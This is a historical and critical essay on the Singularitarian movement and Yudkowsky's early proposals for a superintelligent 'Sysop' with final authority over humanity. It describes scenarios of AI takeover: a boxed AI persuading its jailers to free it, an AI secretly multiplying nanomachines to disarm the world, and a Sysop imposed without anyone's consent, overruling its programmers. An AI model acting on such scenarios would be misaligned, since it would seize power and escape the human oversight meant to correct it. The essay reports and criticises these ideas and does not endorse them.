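# Putting an AI in Charge: The Singularitarian Proposals and Their Critics

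## The extropians, the transhumanists and the Singularitarians

Singularitarianism is a movement that took shape on internet mailing lists in the 1990s. Its members expected people to create an intelligence greater than their own within a few decades, an event they called the Singularity, and they wanted to help bring it about. Around 2000 some of them, chiefly the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed building a superintelligent AI with the right goals and giving it final authority over human affairs. Others have since suggested milder or more elaborate versions, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued about whether any of these proposals would be wise or legitimate.

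Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The Singularitarians branched off from the extropians, a mostly libertarian transhumanist circle whose members distrusted central control of nearly every kind. That is an odd background for people who came to discuss putting a machine in charge of everyone. The explanation starts with an argument older than any of these groups.

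### The Singularity

The argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded, in his best-known line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

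Good attached a condition: the machine has to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People tend to leave out that half of the sentence. The quotation in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the organisation the Singularitarians founded, stops just before it. Good doesn't seem to have worried much about the condition. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

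Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the event its name. His first printed piece on it, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, was a column in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. His widely cited essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), began as a talk at a NASA symposium ten years later. In it he argued that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been making similar predictions about AI for decades, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from a computer alone, a large network together with its users, people closely connected to their machines, or biologists who had learned to improve the brain. Progress would then be so fast that existing models of the future would stop working,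 which is what the borrowed word "singularity" was meant to convey.

Vinge disagreed with Good about control. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not expect laws to prevent its creation, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. He did not expect confinement to work either, and compared the machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the jailers, and sooner or later the prisoner would give them helpful advice that happened to set him free. Vinge also doubted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine weaker than its unrestricted rivals. If all of this is right, people can influence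 only how the process starts, and the Singularitarians later focused on that.

The word has changed its meaning several times. In a letter to a programming magazine, which he reposted to a mailing list in 2001, Yudkowsky traced it from a mathematical function that goes to infinity, to the centre of a black hole, to a breakdown in our ability to understand the future, and then back to infinities again. Gordon Worley, in the undated *Singularitarian FAQ*, offered a version of the infinite kind. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own and moves onto it. Now that it thinks twice as fast, it needs only half the time to produce the next doubling. If the first round takes a time $T$, the whole series takes

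$$T + \tfrac{T}{2} + \tfrac{T}{4} + \dots = 2T,$$

so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite stretch. No physical process does this (Worley allowed that the matter was "not quite so simple"), and nothing in the political argument needs it to. The sense that matters is Yudkowsky's own, which is also close to Vinge's: the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and the change in human affairs that people expect to follow.

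The terms *superintelligence* and *seed AI* come out of the same discussions. MIRI adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Anybody who accepts wisdom as part of the definition has already conceded something to those who would let such a mind decide. A seed AI is a program that starts below human level but can improve its own design, use the better version to find the next improvement, and so on. Its programmers would not first have to work out how to build a mind as good as their own.

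A *hard takeoff* is a rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence so fast that nobody else can catch up or step in. Vinge pointed to a Greg Bear story in which the big changes take hours. Whether anything like that could happen is still disputed. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who had also been a regular on the extropians' list, debated it at length in blog posts in late 2008. The speed of the rise affects who ends up with final authority. Nobody acquires it by default if the rise takes decades, because many AIs and governments will be bargaining with one another throughout, but if it takes an afternoon, whoever or whatever gets there first may end up with that authority whether or not anyone planned it.

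### The extropians

Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. They coined the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) dates the founding of the Extropy Institute to 1992, while *The Subculture*, a later account of the same milieu, dates it to 1990. Bostrom thinks the mailing list mattered more than the institute's conferences, and many people in the mid-1990s first met transhumanist ideas on the list. In a message to the list, More (1996) dated its beginning to August 1991.

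The extropians numbered a couple of hundred when the institute began. The Observer (1995) described their T-shirts, private vocabulary, greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake that ended with both people reaching for the sky. It also reported that their theories drew on Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek. Members took new names, and More had grown up as Max O'Connor. The list's alumni later had a good deal of influence. More, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, counts both Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the participants.

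More wrote down the members' shared beliefs as the Extropian Principles, which he kept revising. Version 2.6, which he posted to the list (More 1996, *The Extropian Principles*), has five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. The last is the political one. In it, More praises orders that nobody designs, with the free market as the leading example, on the ground that prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather. (This argument returns later as an objection to AI rule.) He listed democracy with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism among the things he said society was leaving behind as it evolved towards "a polycentric system of distributed power".

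By the end of 1998 Spontaneous Order, which had itself replaced a principle called Cooperative Diversity, was gone. In an August 1996 message to the list, More (1996) decided to remove it because hardly anyone without a theoretical background understood it, and because it might suggest that extropians liked every spontaneous order, whatever its results. He planned to replace it with Self-Ownership. Two years later a draft of version 3.0 still contained Spontaneous Order, and a subscriber complained in a September 1998 exchange that the new wording endorsed capitalism more strongly than the old. More (October 1998) went further than the complaint required in giving way. He replied that markets were usually the best arrangement for the time being, but that he no longer wanted to make them essential, and that a moneyless system would be perfectly compatible if somebody could get it to work.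 He still ruled out "a Stalinist transhumanism". Ten days later he announced a version with Open Society in place of Spontaneous Order.

*The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) uses "Open Society" to mean free speech, freedom to experiment, the rule of law and decentralised power. "Extropians seek neither to rule nor to be ruled," More writes. One member of the list expressed "surprise and chagrin" that extropians no longer had to be libertarians. More (December 1998) answered that libertarianism was one specific theory about how to protect an open society and that people could reasonably hold others. But those who wanted experts to organise society and push it into the future could, in his view, call themselves only transhumanists, not extropians.

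In version 2.6 More says that no group of experts can understand and control the complexity of an economy and society. In version 3.0 he adds that the society is "composed of other individuals like themselves". It is hard to know whether he meant anything by the addition, but it narrows the claim to human planners who are no cleverer than the people they plan for, and leaves open what a much greater intelligence could do. But in the section on optimism he condemns the hope that some external force will solve our problems. His examples are God, the State and extraterrestrials, and a benevolent superintelligence would easily fit on that list.

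The Singularity was never central for the extropians. Version 2.6 of the Extropian Principles mentions it once, as where acceleration leads "in the eyes of some of us", and version 3.0 keeps the sentence on acceleration but drops the mention.

### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and the utilitarian philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 for transhumanists of every political colour. They also wanted academic respectability and distance from the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. More than fifty people commented on drafts of the association's founding FAQ. In *What Is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) described transhumanists as united in rejecting the usual assumption that human nature is constant and that politics can change only things like wealth and culture. This shared position leaves economic questions open.

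Some members used that freedom to move left. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the sociologist James Hughes argued for what he called democratic transhumanism. According to Bostrom's summary, Hughes kept the extropians' views on enhancement and their liberal views on culture, but replaced their laissez-faire economics with social democracy. He held that governments should test new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone, not only the rich and the technically adept. The association still exists under the name Humanity+, while the Extropy Institute closed in 2006.

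The extropians and Hughes disagreed about who should govern a world of radically enhanced people. The extropians preferred as little government as possible, while Hughes wanted an elected government with a larger role. The Singularitarians expected the question to change once something smarter than any voter or legislator existed.

### The Singularitarian Principles

An extropian who called himself Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991. The word at first described an opinion, and Yudkowsky quotes someone else's earlier definition, which covers anyone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history. By 1998 *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post to the extropians' list, had used the phrase "the Singularitarian philosophy" and suggested that the reward for serving it might be a painful death for the entire human race. In April 1999 Yudkowsky,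 then nineteen, launched a separate Singularitarian mailing list to pool its subscribers' time, brains, influence and money. He named the extropians' list as its parent.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000), dated 1 January 2000, was Yudkowsky's attempt to settle what "Singularitarian" meant. That October he asked another subscriber for her opinion of it, reread it himself and conceded that it needed revising. A revised edition followed in April 2001. (The site on which he kept it already had "sysop" in its name, after his proposal for an AI that would block coercion everywhere.) He says that in an earlier draft he tried to make every principle an exact test that would apply even to a Singularitarian AI, but most of them needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. He kept four as definitions and turned the rest into descriptions, which a Singularitarian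 could reject without ceasing to be one.

The principle called Singularity is more about the dream than the event. Yudkowsky observes that people disagree wildly about what the Singularity will be, with one person expecting an economic boom that ends hunger and another expecting the planet's mass to become computers. He thinks this should make surprisingly little difference to what they do now. But what they imagine does affect who they become, because anyone who spends years picturing the most intelligent mind imaginable starts to judge their own thinking against it.

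The word "Singularitarian" used to describe a belief, but it now means somebody who both thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence by technology is desirable and works to that end. Yudkowsky roughly scores this activism at 25% for helping when the occasion arises, 50% for looking for occasions, and 80% for planning and creating them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "The Singularitarian Principles" includes a principle called ultratechnology, which holds that the Singularity must be a natural event with technological causes. He distinguishes magic, which needs a spell, from technology, which needs a button, and uses "ultratechnology" for technology with especially impressive results. A member may privately identify the Singularity with Armageddon as long as the belief stays out of the engineering and, preferably, out of conversation. He plainly expected cranks and wanted grounds for disowning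 them, but people have compared the movement to a religion ever since.

Globalism excludes anyone who wants a private Singularity. Yudkowsky compares this to liberty. A libertarian wants liberty for everyone, whatever his motive, and a person who wants it only for himself might as well be a dictator. Likewise, a Singularitarian may want to become a god, provided that everyone else can too. He may believe that the Singularity will exterminate humanity, but then he has to believe that it will exterminate him too. And if he thinks the first group to build AI will control the universe, he must be willing to let another Singularitarian's group be first. Yudkowsky himself doubted that last scenario, because he thought the differences between individual humans would be too small to affect forces on that scale.

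None of these four covers who should govern. That question comes up in the descriptive principles, where the inheritance from the extropians is explicit. Under Independence, Yudkowsky traces the movement's intellectual heritage to transhumanism and extropianism, with their individualism and "quite explicit antiauthoritarianism". Under Nonsuppression he writes more bluntly that "Singularitarian grew out of transhumanist anarchocapitalism", which in turn grew out of libertarian science fiction. Anarcho-capitalism is the view that markets and private contracts should replace the state. David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a standard defence of it, is among the first ten books on More's reading list for extropians.

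Independence means that each Singularitarian pursues the goal as a personal one and needs nobody's permission. Yudkowsky, Vinge and any institution have only the authority that other Singularitarians choose to grant them. Yudkowsky goes further than the extropians did, calling an organisation of a thousand people a shared delusion in a thousand heads, perhaps useful but without moral force. Suppose Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill, so Alice funds Bob and Bob hires Carol. Yudkowsky says that none of them owes the others anything, since each is using the others for an end they all share. He rejects the usual view that Bob owes Alice gratitude and Carol owes Bob obedience, and says the pecking order is only "the human way of doing things". He admits that this may be more his personal philosophy than the movement's, and that nobody has yet seen how well it works.

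He attacks only human authorities here, and his complaint is about human instincts, which evolved to serve a hunter-gatherer's reproductive fitness, whatever purpose people claim for them. A reader could agree with all of this and still not object to a mind that never had those instincts.

The principle of Intelligence makes such a mind look attractive. Yudkowsky argues that a Neanderthal could not have followed the arguments we now use to decide what is right, and that virtually everyone in the past, including his own earlier selves, would have got these questions wrong because nobody had yet thought of some necessary argument. He sees no reason to suppose that we have now found them all. It therefore makes more sense to value the capacity to find better arguments than any present conclusion, a position he calls "the sovereignty of intelligence". This also explains why he wanted a Friendly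 AI (his term for one whose goals stay beneficial to people however capable it becomes) to match or exceed humans at philosophy, when others might have settled for giving it an approved kind of altruism. The argument has some force as a claim about who is more likely to be right. Who may give orders is a separate question, and Yudkowsky does not extend the argument to it in the *Principles*, although the word "sovereignty" hints at it.

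Nonsuppression forbids trying to stop other people's technologies. Yudkowsky held to it even though he believed that nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) would lead to a very short, planetwide war, and he opposed any move to delay it. He gave four reasons, which vary in quality. The first was that for every person who fears nanotechnology and loves AI, another holds the reverse opinion, so if they sabotage each other's work, both end up worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The second was that bans in the democracies leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. The third was that public panic spreads from one technology to the next, and he compared stirring it up to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. The fourth was that humans should not trust themselves to know which research the future can do without, since perhaps the hardware for AI would need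 nanotechnology.

The rule has exceptions. Yudkowsky accepted stopping the spread of dangerous weapons once they existed, and acting against any project that moved against one's own. He compares the principle to the anarcho-capitalist rule against *initiating* force, which has always allowed force in response. An enforcer that acted only against coercion would therefore not obviously violate the principle, and this left room for the Sysop.

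He explains under "Solidarity" why he wanted to hurry. He thought somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that the only choice was which came first. He argued that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also thought the coercion needed for a serious delay would drive the work underground, and in the meantime 150,000 people were dying every day.

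### What became of the institute and the word

Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* on the same New Year's Day that he gave as the date of the *Principles*. It proposed starting an AI industry through open-source development, with 2010 as the target date. He later added a note saying that much of the plan became obsolete once the Singularity Institute existed. The institute, founded in July 2000, was a small non-profit with Yudkowsky as its researcher, and its first purpose was to build a seed AI. Discussion moved to a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how much strange futurism a person can hear about without being shocked.

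The people around the institute and the list did not agree on how the future should be governed. Worley defines a Singularitarian as a person who advocates the Singularity and works to produce it, and he describes Yudkowsky's *Principles* as "just his ideas". He names the Sysop among the movement's leading ideas and as the safeguard against a hostile AI after the Singularity, but he does not require Singularitarians to support it. He also tells frightened readers that a safe Singularity should leave them free to live much as before. Many people who used the label never proposed that an AI should rule anyone. Some hoped to enhance human brains, which fully qualified them as Singularitarians under Yudkowsky's definition.

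The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the word to a far larger audience and broadened its meaning again. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used "Singularitarian" for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This definition dropped the requirement to do anything and was close to Mark Plus's original one. Kurzweil envisioned people merging with their machines, which would leave no separate AI to put in charge.

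The institute moved away from the goal in its name. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as lowering the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and doesn't mention bringing one forward. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and it now prefers Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" to Vinge's "Singularity". MIRI's FAQ puts Yudkowsky's own forecast for that event at 2060 or earlier, up to half a century after the target date of his plan. Yudkowsky had written the principle of Nonsuppression, but in 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence.

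## The 2001 proposal for one superintelligence that enforces basic rules everywhere

In 1999 Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology more than any other technology, and he wanted a superintelligence to arrive first and protect people from it. *The Plan to Singularity* therefore used "Singularity" for a goal as well as an event. The goal was for at least one transhuman, meaning any mind well above the human level, to exist and be powerful enough to avert disaster and move on to whatever came next. A brilliant adviser whom every government could ignore would not have met this goal. Failure was any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, though he thought a war with billions of deaths would probably count as a partial failure.

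### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky set his deadline using CRNS ("Current Rate No Singularity") time, his estimate of when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and none of the others came first to speed it up. He put nanotechnology around 2010, AI in 2020, and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, in 2040. He thought an organised effort could close the ten-year gap between AI and nanotechnology, since AI is comparatively easy to invest in. He saw no hope of closing the thirty-year gap for uploading, so he ruled it out, though some people preferred it. The 2010 date was therefore a deadline for AI and not a forecast, and he would rather have finished by 2005.

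Nobody has yet built the self-copying molecular machines he had in mind, so the deadline was wrong. That removes his particular reason for hurrying, but anyone who fears a different weapon could make the same argument.

He expected nanotechnology to end in war because nanotechnological weapons would lack the built-in limitations that, he wrote, make nuclear war unlikely. He pictured powerful organisations rushing to develop the military uses, keeping the technology from everyone else, and exploiting their lead through blackmail or attack. The motives are plausible, but he admitted that he could not work out what stages the technology would go through or how anyone, himself included, would react to it. He still concluded that people could not risk being "picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity they got.

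In case nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence, he suggested space stations where part of humanity could survive, and an AI designed in advance to run on nanotechnological computers, whose raw power might make up for the AI's lack of intelligence. He also described "Zetetics", people who would learn to catch themselves rationalising by watching their own brain activity on a scanner. They might be hard to corrupt, and a desperate government might give them ultimate power, though he called this a "fringe probability". This plan gives humans the role that his main proposal gives an AI, and he clearly trusted the AI more.

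In the plan's last technical step, "Transcendence", an AI named Elisson improves itself past the human level and takes over leadership of the project. Using a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesiser, it develops working nanotechnology in perhaps a couple of days. Its microscopic machines multiply in secret until there are enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, which protects both the AI and humanity from human violence. The plan ends there and doesn't say what the AI would then do with its power. The closest it comes to a policy is an epigraph Yudkowsky took from the science fiction writer Cordwainer Smith: "Watch, but do not govern; stop war, but do not wage it".

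### What makes an AI Friendly

An AI that can disarm every army needs the right goals, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, tried to work out how programmers could provide them. By "Friendly AI" he means the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world, however far they advance after that. Programmers therefore may not rely on the AI's limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such methods fail once it improves. They should also assume that nobody will be able to restrain it by force.

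Yudkowsky compares this with building a toll bridge. A careful investor assumes half the expected traffic, while a careful engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. In his view, programmers should likewise assume that the AI will rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours, that it will have its own nanotechnology, and that nobody will get a second try after an irrecoverable mistake. These assumptions are meant as safety margins, but he also thought that a single AI would most likely rise very rapidly, and the rest of the proposal relies on that.

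The definition does not specify what benefits people. His short answer was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and the word "involuntary" is important. Under his model, called volition-based Friendliness, an AI must not cause anyone pain, death or alteration against their will, should try to address these things where it finds them, and should try to carry out people's requests. It leaves the question of whether life is better than death to the person whose life it is.

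Yudkowsky did not want the AI to be stuck with his opinion on this, or any other programmer's. It would treat its initial goals as the work of fallible people and therefore open to correction, so it would need a standard to correct them by. He divides a person into three layers: the complex mental machinery that nearly all humans share, which he calls "panhuman"; quantities that vary along a bell curve, such as the strength of an emotion; and personal beliefs and ideas. He wanted the AI to take its standard from the first two layers and ignore the programmers' personal beliefs. In effect, it would add everyone's preferences together. Selfish preferences, such as each person's wish to have everything, point in different directions and largely cancel out, while altruistic ones point the same way and reinforce one another. He compares the altruistic preferences to a laser and the selfish ones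 to ordinary light.

Yudkowsky's example is two children with a candy bar. The boy wants all of it, and the girl wants half each. Splitting the difference would give the boy three quarters, which is unfair because the fair division was already half each. At this bottom level the majority therefore decides, and if 95% of people think equal shares are fair while the other 5% each want the whole Solar System, the 5% don't change the outcome. The example is good but easy. He uses the 95% figure again for people who would object to an AI exterminating humanity to solve a mathematical problem, but agreement on that is little evidence of whether people's views on harder questions have a common centre. Yudkowsky called a central part of the underlying theory "very tentative", and in 2004 he replaced the scheme with coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what people would want if they knew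 more.

### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

The *Transition Guide* is a Friendly seed AI that has become superintelligent and has acquired the tools to guide humanity safely through whatever comes next. Yudkowsky thought its power would follow almost automatically from its intelligence. For example, a mind that had solved the problem of how proteins fold could order DNA from one commercial laboratory, have another turn it into proteins, and have nanotechnology about as soon as the deliveries arrived. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predict the shapes of many proteins accurately, but no such nanotechnology has followed. A superintelligence might still find another route.

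If the Guide could have nearly absolute physical power, it would have to decide whether to take it. Some people had told Yudkowsky that no really Friendly AI would. He replied that they were confusing absolute physical power with absolute *social* power, the kind a human dictator has. He argued that an entity with unlimited power could use it only in ways nobody would find obnoxious, or never use it at all, and then it might as well not exist as far as we are concerned. He accepted that among humans the only practical way to keep people free is to make sure nobody is able to interfere with them. He exempted the Guide because he thought power corrupts only humans, and he wanted it to become as powerful as it could as fast as it could.

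The Guide might then build a *Sysop*, or turn itself into one. The Sysop is a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and later for all the space humans occupy. Yudkowsky places it somewhere between a wish-granting genie and a law of physics. An ordinary computer's operating system gives each program its own region of memory and blocks other programs from writing there. The Sysop would protect people and the matter they own in the same way. Killing, injuring or altering someone without their permission would be as impossible as violating the conservation of momentum. There would be no need for police or punishment, because no one could complete a crime. Yudkowsky also calls the Sysop "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself", although the parties to a treaty usually sign it.

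The inhabitants could ask the superintelligence for anything within those rules, including to become superintelligent themselves. It would refuse requests to kill someone, use more than one's share of the Solar System's resources, or upload another person against their will.

Yudkowsky expected events to go roughly like this:

1. The Transition Guide develops nanotechnology by the fastest physical route available.
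2. It constructs a Sysop or enhances itself into one.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with microscopic machines of whatever kind turns out to be the limit of technology.
4. It offers every living person a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on Earth. People may also stay for a while to think about it.

Each person's share, a six-billionth of the Solar System, would have about a third of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, with nearly all of that mass in the Sun. Everyone would get the same share because a superintelligence with nanotechnology "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own". He offered this in answer to the common worry that only the rich would benefit from the Singularity.

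The Sysop's machines are already everywhere by the time anyone receives an offer. People then get a generous choice of how to live under the Sysop, but nobody asks them whether there should be one.

### Why one authority and not many

The main alternative came from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most humans live as software in "polises". These are computers a few metres across that each run their own operating system and belong to a loose coalition. Yudkowsky thought the novel was probably the best available writing for picturing such a life, though he also thought most of it was wrong. The arrangement ought to appeal to anyone who shares the extropians' preference for distributed power, because people can choose the superintelligence whose rules they like and move in. Yudkowsky writes that it "only takes one aggressor to make a war", and asks why such a world would stay at peace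 merely because everyone in it is free, immortal and rich.

Much depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage at the limit of technology. He says either could, and he argues against the polises in both cases.

In the first argument, Yudkowsky imagines each new superintelligence founding its own polis. Of the fifteen he lists, twelve are good, two are "evil solipsists" that presumably keep to themselves, and the last is an aggressor that swallows everyone in the Solar System who isn't already behind another superintelligence's defences. If attack beats defence, the people behind those defences are presumably not safe either. He compares the eventual appearance of an aggressor to turning up the ace of spades after flipping through enough of a deck of cards.

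He gives no probability, but the ace of spades suggests one. If each new superintelligence has a chance $p$ of being an aggressor, and the cases are independent, then the chance of getting at least one aggressor among $n$ arrivals is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 1/52$ and $n = 52$ this gives $1-(51/52)^{52} \approx 0.64$. Independent arrivals are like drawing a card, putting it back and reshuffling, so 52 of them don't guarantee an ace as turning over the whole deck would. The chance passes 50% at the 36th arrival and 95% at the 155th. Elsewhere Yudkowsky guesses that, once computing power is abundant and careless projects have an advantage, humanity might survive ten competing leading projects but not a hundred. At one in 52, ten arrivals give an 18% chance of an aggressor and a hundred give 86%, which fits his guess quite well, though he didn't derive one from the other.

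The formula holds only if the cases are independent, and they might well not be, because developers copy one another. If all 52 superintelligences came from one design and shared its faults completely, the chance of an aggressor would fall from 64% to 2%, but in that 2% case all 52 would be aggressors. Good superintelligences that already exist might also inspect new ones or help build them, which would make later ones less likely to be aggressors than earlier ones.

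I think most readers would agree that the step from "there is an aggressor" to "the aggressor wins" is the weaker one, because by then the aggressor may face dozens of others with a head start.

The chance of a disaster is much lower if the others stop most aggressors. If each aggressor has a chance $s$ of succeeding, the chance of a disaster is $1-(1-ps)^n$. With 52 arrivals, it falls from 64% to 9.5% if one aggressor in ten succeeds, and to 1% if one in a hundred does.

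### The same arithmetic for the Sysop

We need to compare those figures with the chance that the single Sysop is itself flawed. If it also has a 1 in 52 chance of being an aggressor, the risk is about 2%, because there is only one Sysop. The polises do better than that only if they stop about 98% of aggressors, which would be hard. But if the Sysop has a 10% chance of being flawed, they need to stop only about 90%. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, Worley thought that an AI built at the time of writing would very probably turn out badly, though he expected the odds to improve within a few years as people learned to make Friendly AI.

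Comparing the risks of the two arrangements defends the proposal better than insisting that its own risk is low. In Yudkowsky's default scenario, the first superintelligence gets nearly absolute power whatever anyone prefers, so if it is hostile, no coalition of polises ever forms. That risk therefore counts equally against a Sysop and a coalition, but a coalition adds the risk from every later superintelligence. This argument is strong if the takeoff is hard. In a slow takeoff, several superintelligences could develop at the same time, and making one of them the Sysop would create a new risk.

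Even with a hard takeoff, the risks of the two arrangements cancel out only if the first AI is outright hostile. If it means well but is wrong about which beings count as persons, a Sysop would apply that mistake everywhere. A polis with the same mistake would wrong only its own inhabitants, and people elsewhere could see the result and avoid it.

A Sysop must also stay good for as long as it rules, and if each revision of its own design carries a small independent risk of failure, the total risk grows with every revision. Yudkowsky replied that the revisions would not be random. Gandhi had the capacity to become evil but didn't want to, because he cared about people. Likewise, a Friendly AI would see that giving itself unFriendly goals was an unFriendly thing to do. This argument covers deliberate changes; for accidental ones, Yudkowsky relied on the AI's ability to inspect its own source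 code and correct any errors it found.

He never said what chance of failure would be acceptable, but he did give a rule. The AI should be at least as good as anything that a living human, or an uploaded human who had improved himself to superintelligence, would come up with. If nobody can be sure of that, the added risk of going ahead should be small compared with the risk of "planetary Armageddon" from nanotechnology, biological warfare or an unFriendly AI. He thought people reason badly about these choices because they treat all risks of extinction as equally unacceptable. They may prefer a plan with a 95% chance of incurring a 90% risk, and a supposed 5% chance of avoiding all risk, to a plan that incurs a 20% risk for certain, even though the first plan has about an 86% chance of killing everyone. His rule is sensible, but it makes the required quality of the AI depend on how dangerous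 the rest of the world looks, and in 2001 he was convinced that it was very dangerous.

### The society behind perfect walls

If defence beats attack, aggressors are no longer much of a problem, but Yudkowsky thinks a worse problem replaces them. Some polis may have no rule against coercion, and its ruling class may create trillions of conscious beings in order to torture them. He calls this a "hell polis". Nobody could stop it, because the scenario assumes that nobody can break through its defences.

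Unlike the danger in the deck of cards argument, the hell polis threatens no one outside it, so this argument won't persuade someone who cares only about his own safety. For everyone else it is the harder argument to answer, because a single sufficiently cruel founder would be enough, and he could have far more victims than any human tyranny. People who accept that outsiders may sometimes intervene to stop a massacre already accept the principle behind this argument.

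Yudkowsky does not consider a case that falls between the two arguments, in which defences are strong enough to hold off one aggressor but too weak to hold off fifty allies. A coalition could then contain the aggressor and also force its way into the hell polis. The coalition would still have to notice the crime, agree to act and win, whereas a Sysop would have prevented the crime from starting.

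He also rejects the idea that a group of AIs would be more trustworthy than one. He says groups of humans correct their members' errors because each person rationalises his own mistakes but sees through other people's, and because selfish aims differ from one person to the next. An AI, in his view, need not rationalise or be selfish. "Humans are like Legos," he writes, and have to be snapped together into absurd structures, whereas AI is like clay that a designer can form into any shape in one piece. He argues that if something can't be done with one AI, it can't be done with two. This may be right about ability, but it is less convincing about error, since a second AI from a different team, with a different design, could catch a fault that the first team had built into every part of its AI.

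### The limits on the Sysop

Respect for individual choice comes first, and Yudkowsky suspected that it might turn out to be the only part of Friendliness that mattered. He quotes a passage from *Diaspora* that shows how much suffering this principle could allow. Nobody may intervene in a citizen's mind without consent, so one who goes mad can spend tens of thousands of subjective years in confusion and pain, too damaged to authorise help. In his annotations, Yudkowsky asks whether the citizen saw this coming and why he hadn't authorised help in advance. Advance consent would deal with many such cases. Yudkowsky also writes "defined how?" beside both "self-aware" and "intervention without consent". He leaves those two questions open, although a Sysop would have to answer them before it could enforce anything.

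The Sysop should also keep out of sight. A person who hated the thought of interference could do anything he wanted with the matter he controlled and never notice a Sysop, unless he tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at someone else's house. He would then get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky said that this sounds like a child's fantasy, and that his point was only that an omnipotent being need not meddle. Communities that wanted extra rules might run them on top of the Sysop's, as "Sysop skins", though he doubted that the real future would be so familiar.

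People who declined to upload, whom he called "pedestrians", might keep the Earth. He thought this would be fair if they made up at least as large a fraction of humanity as the Earth does of the Solar System's mass. That is about three millionths, or 18,000 people out of six billion. But pedestrians would still be under the Sysop's authority. It would stay on Earth too, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes", to make sure that nobody started a hell polis, absorbed the other refugees or created an AI on a home computer in order to torment it.

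Equal shares are a problem because software can copy itself. If the Sysop divided the Solar System again whenever a new person came into existence, humanity might clone itself into poverty within three subjective seconds. Yudkowsky proposes dividing the available matter once, among the people alive at the Singularity, and tracking property rights from then on. Anyone creating a new citizen would have to hand over a minimum living space, perhaps enough computing power to run a transhuman mind until the end of the universe, or until mining probes return from Alpha Centauri. He offers this only to show that the problem has a solution, but a Sysop would then be enforcing a particular system of property as well as a ban on violence.

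The most important limit on the scheme is that Yudkowsky did not want programmers to write the Sysop into the AI's goals. The Sysop is a *subgoal*, worth having only for its results, and the AI should want it only as long as it predicts those results. If someone showed that the aggressor and the hell polis were not real problems, or that a Sysop would not help with them, his reason for expecting one would disappear. He lists other findings that would lead a Friendly AI to prefer many independent civilisations: that no one entity can be trusted with power, that relying on a single entity is unsafe, that imposing any single moral rule on everyone is unacceptable, or that the frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh the suffering in hell polises.

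Yudkowsky calls all of these factual statements, but at least one is a moral claim. No prediction can settle whether it is acceptable to impose one moral rule on everyone. Another problem is that the Transition Guide, the AI that would become the Sysop or build it, also decides whether the case for a Sysop holds. Yudkowsky sees this as an advantage because the Guide would know far more than its programmers about what lies beyond the Singularity, and he says outright that the programmers do not get to decide.

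## Later versions: extrapolated wishes, temporary guardians and single decisive acts

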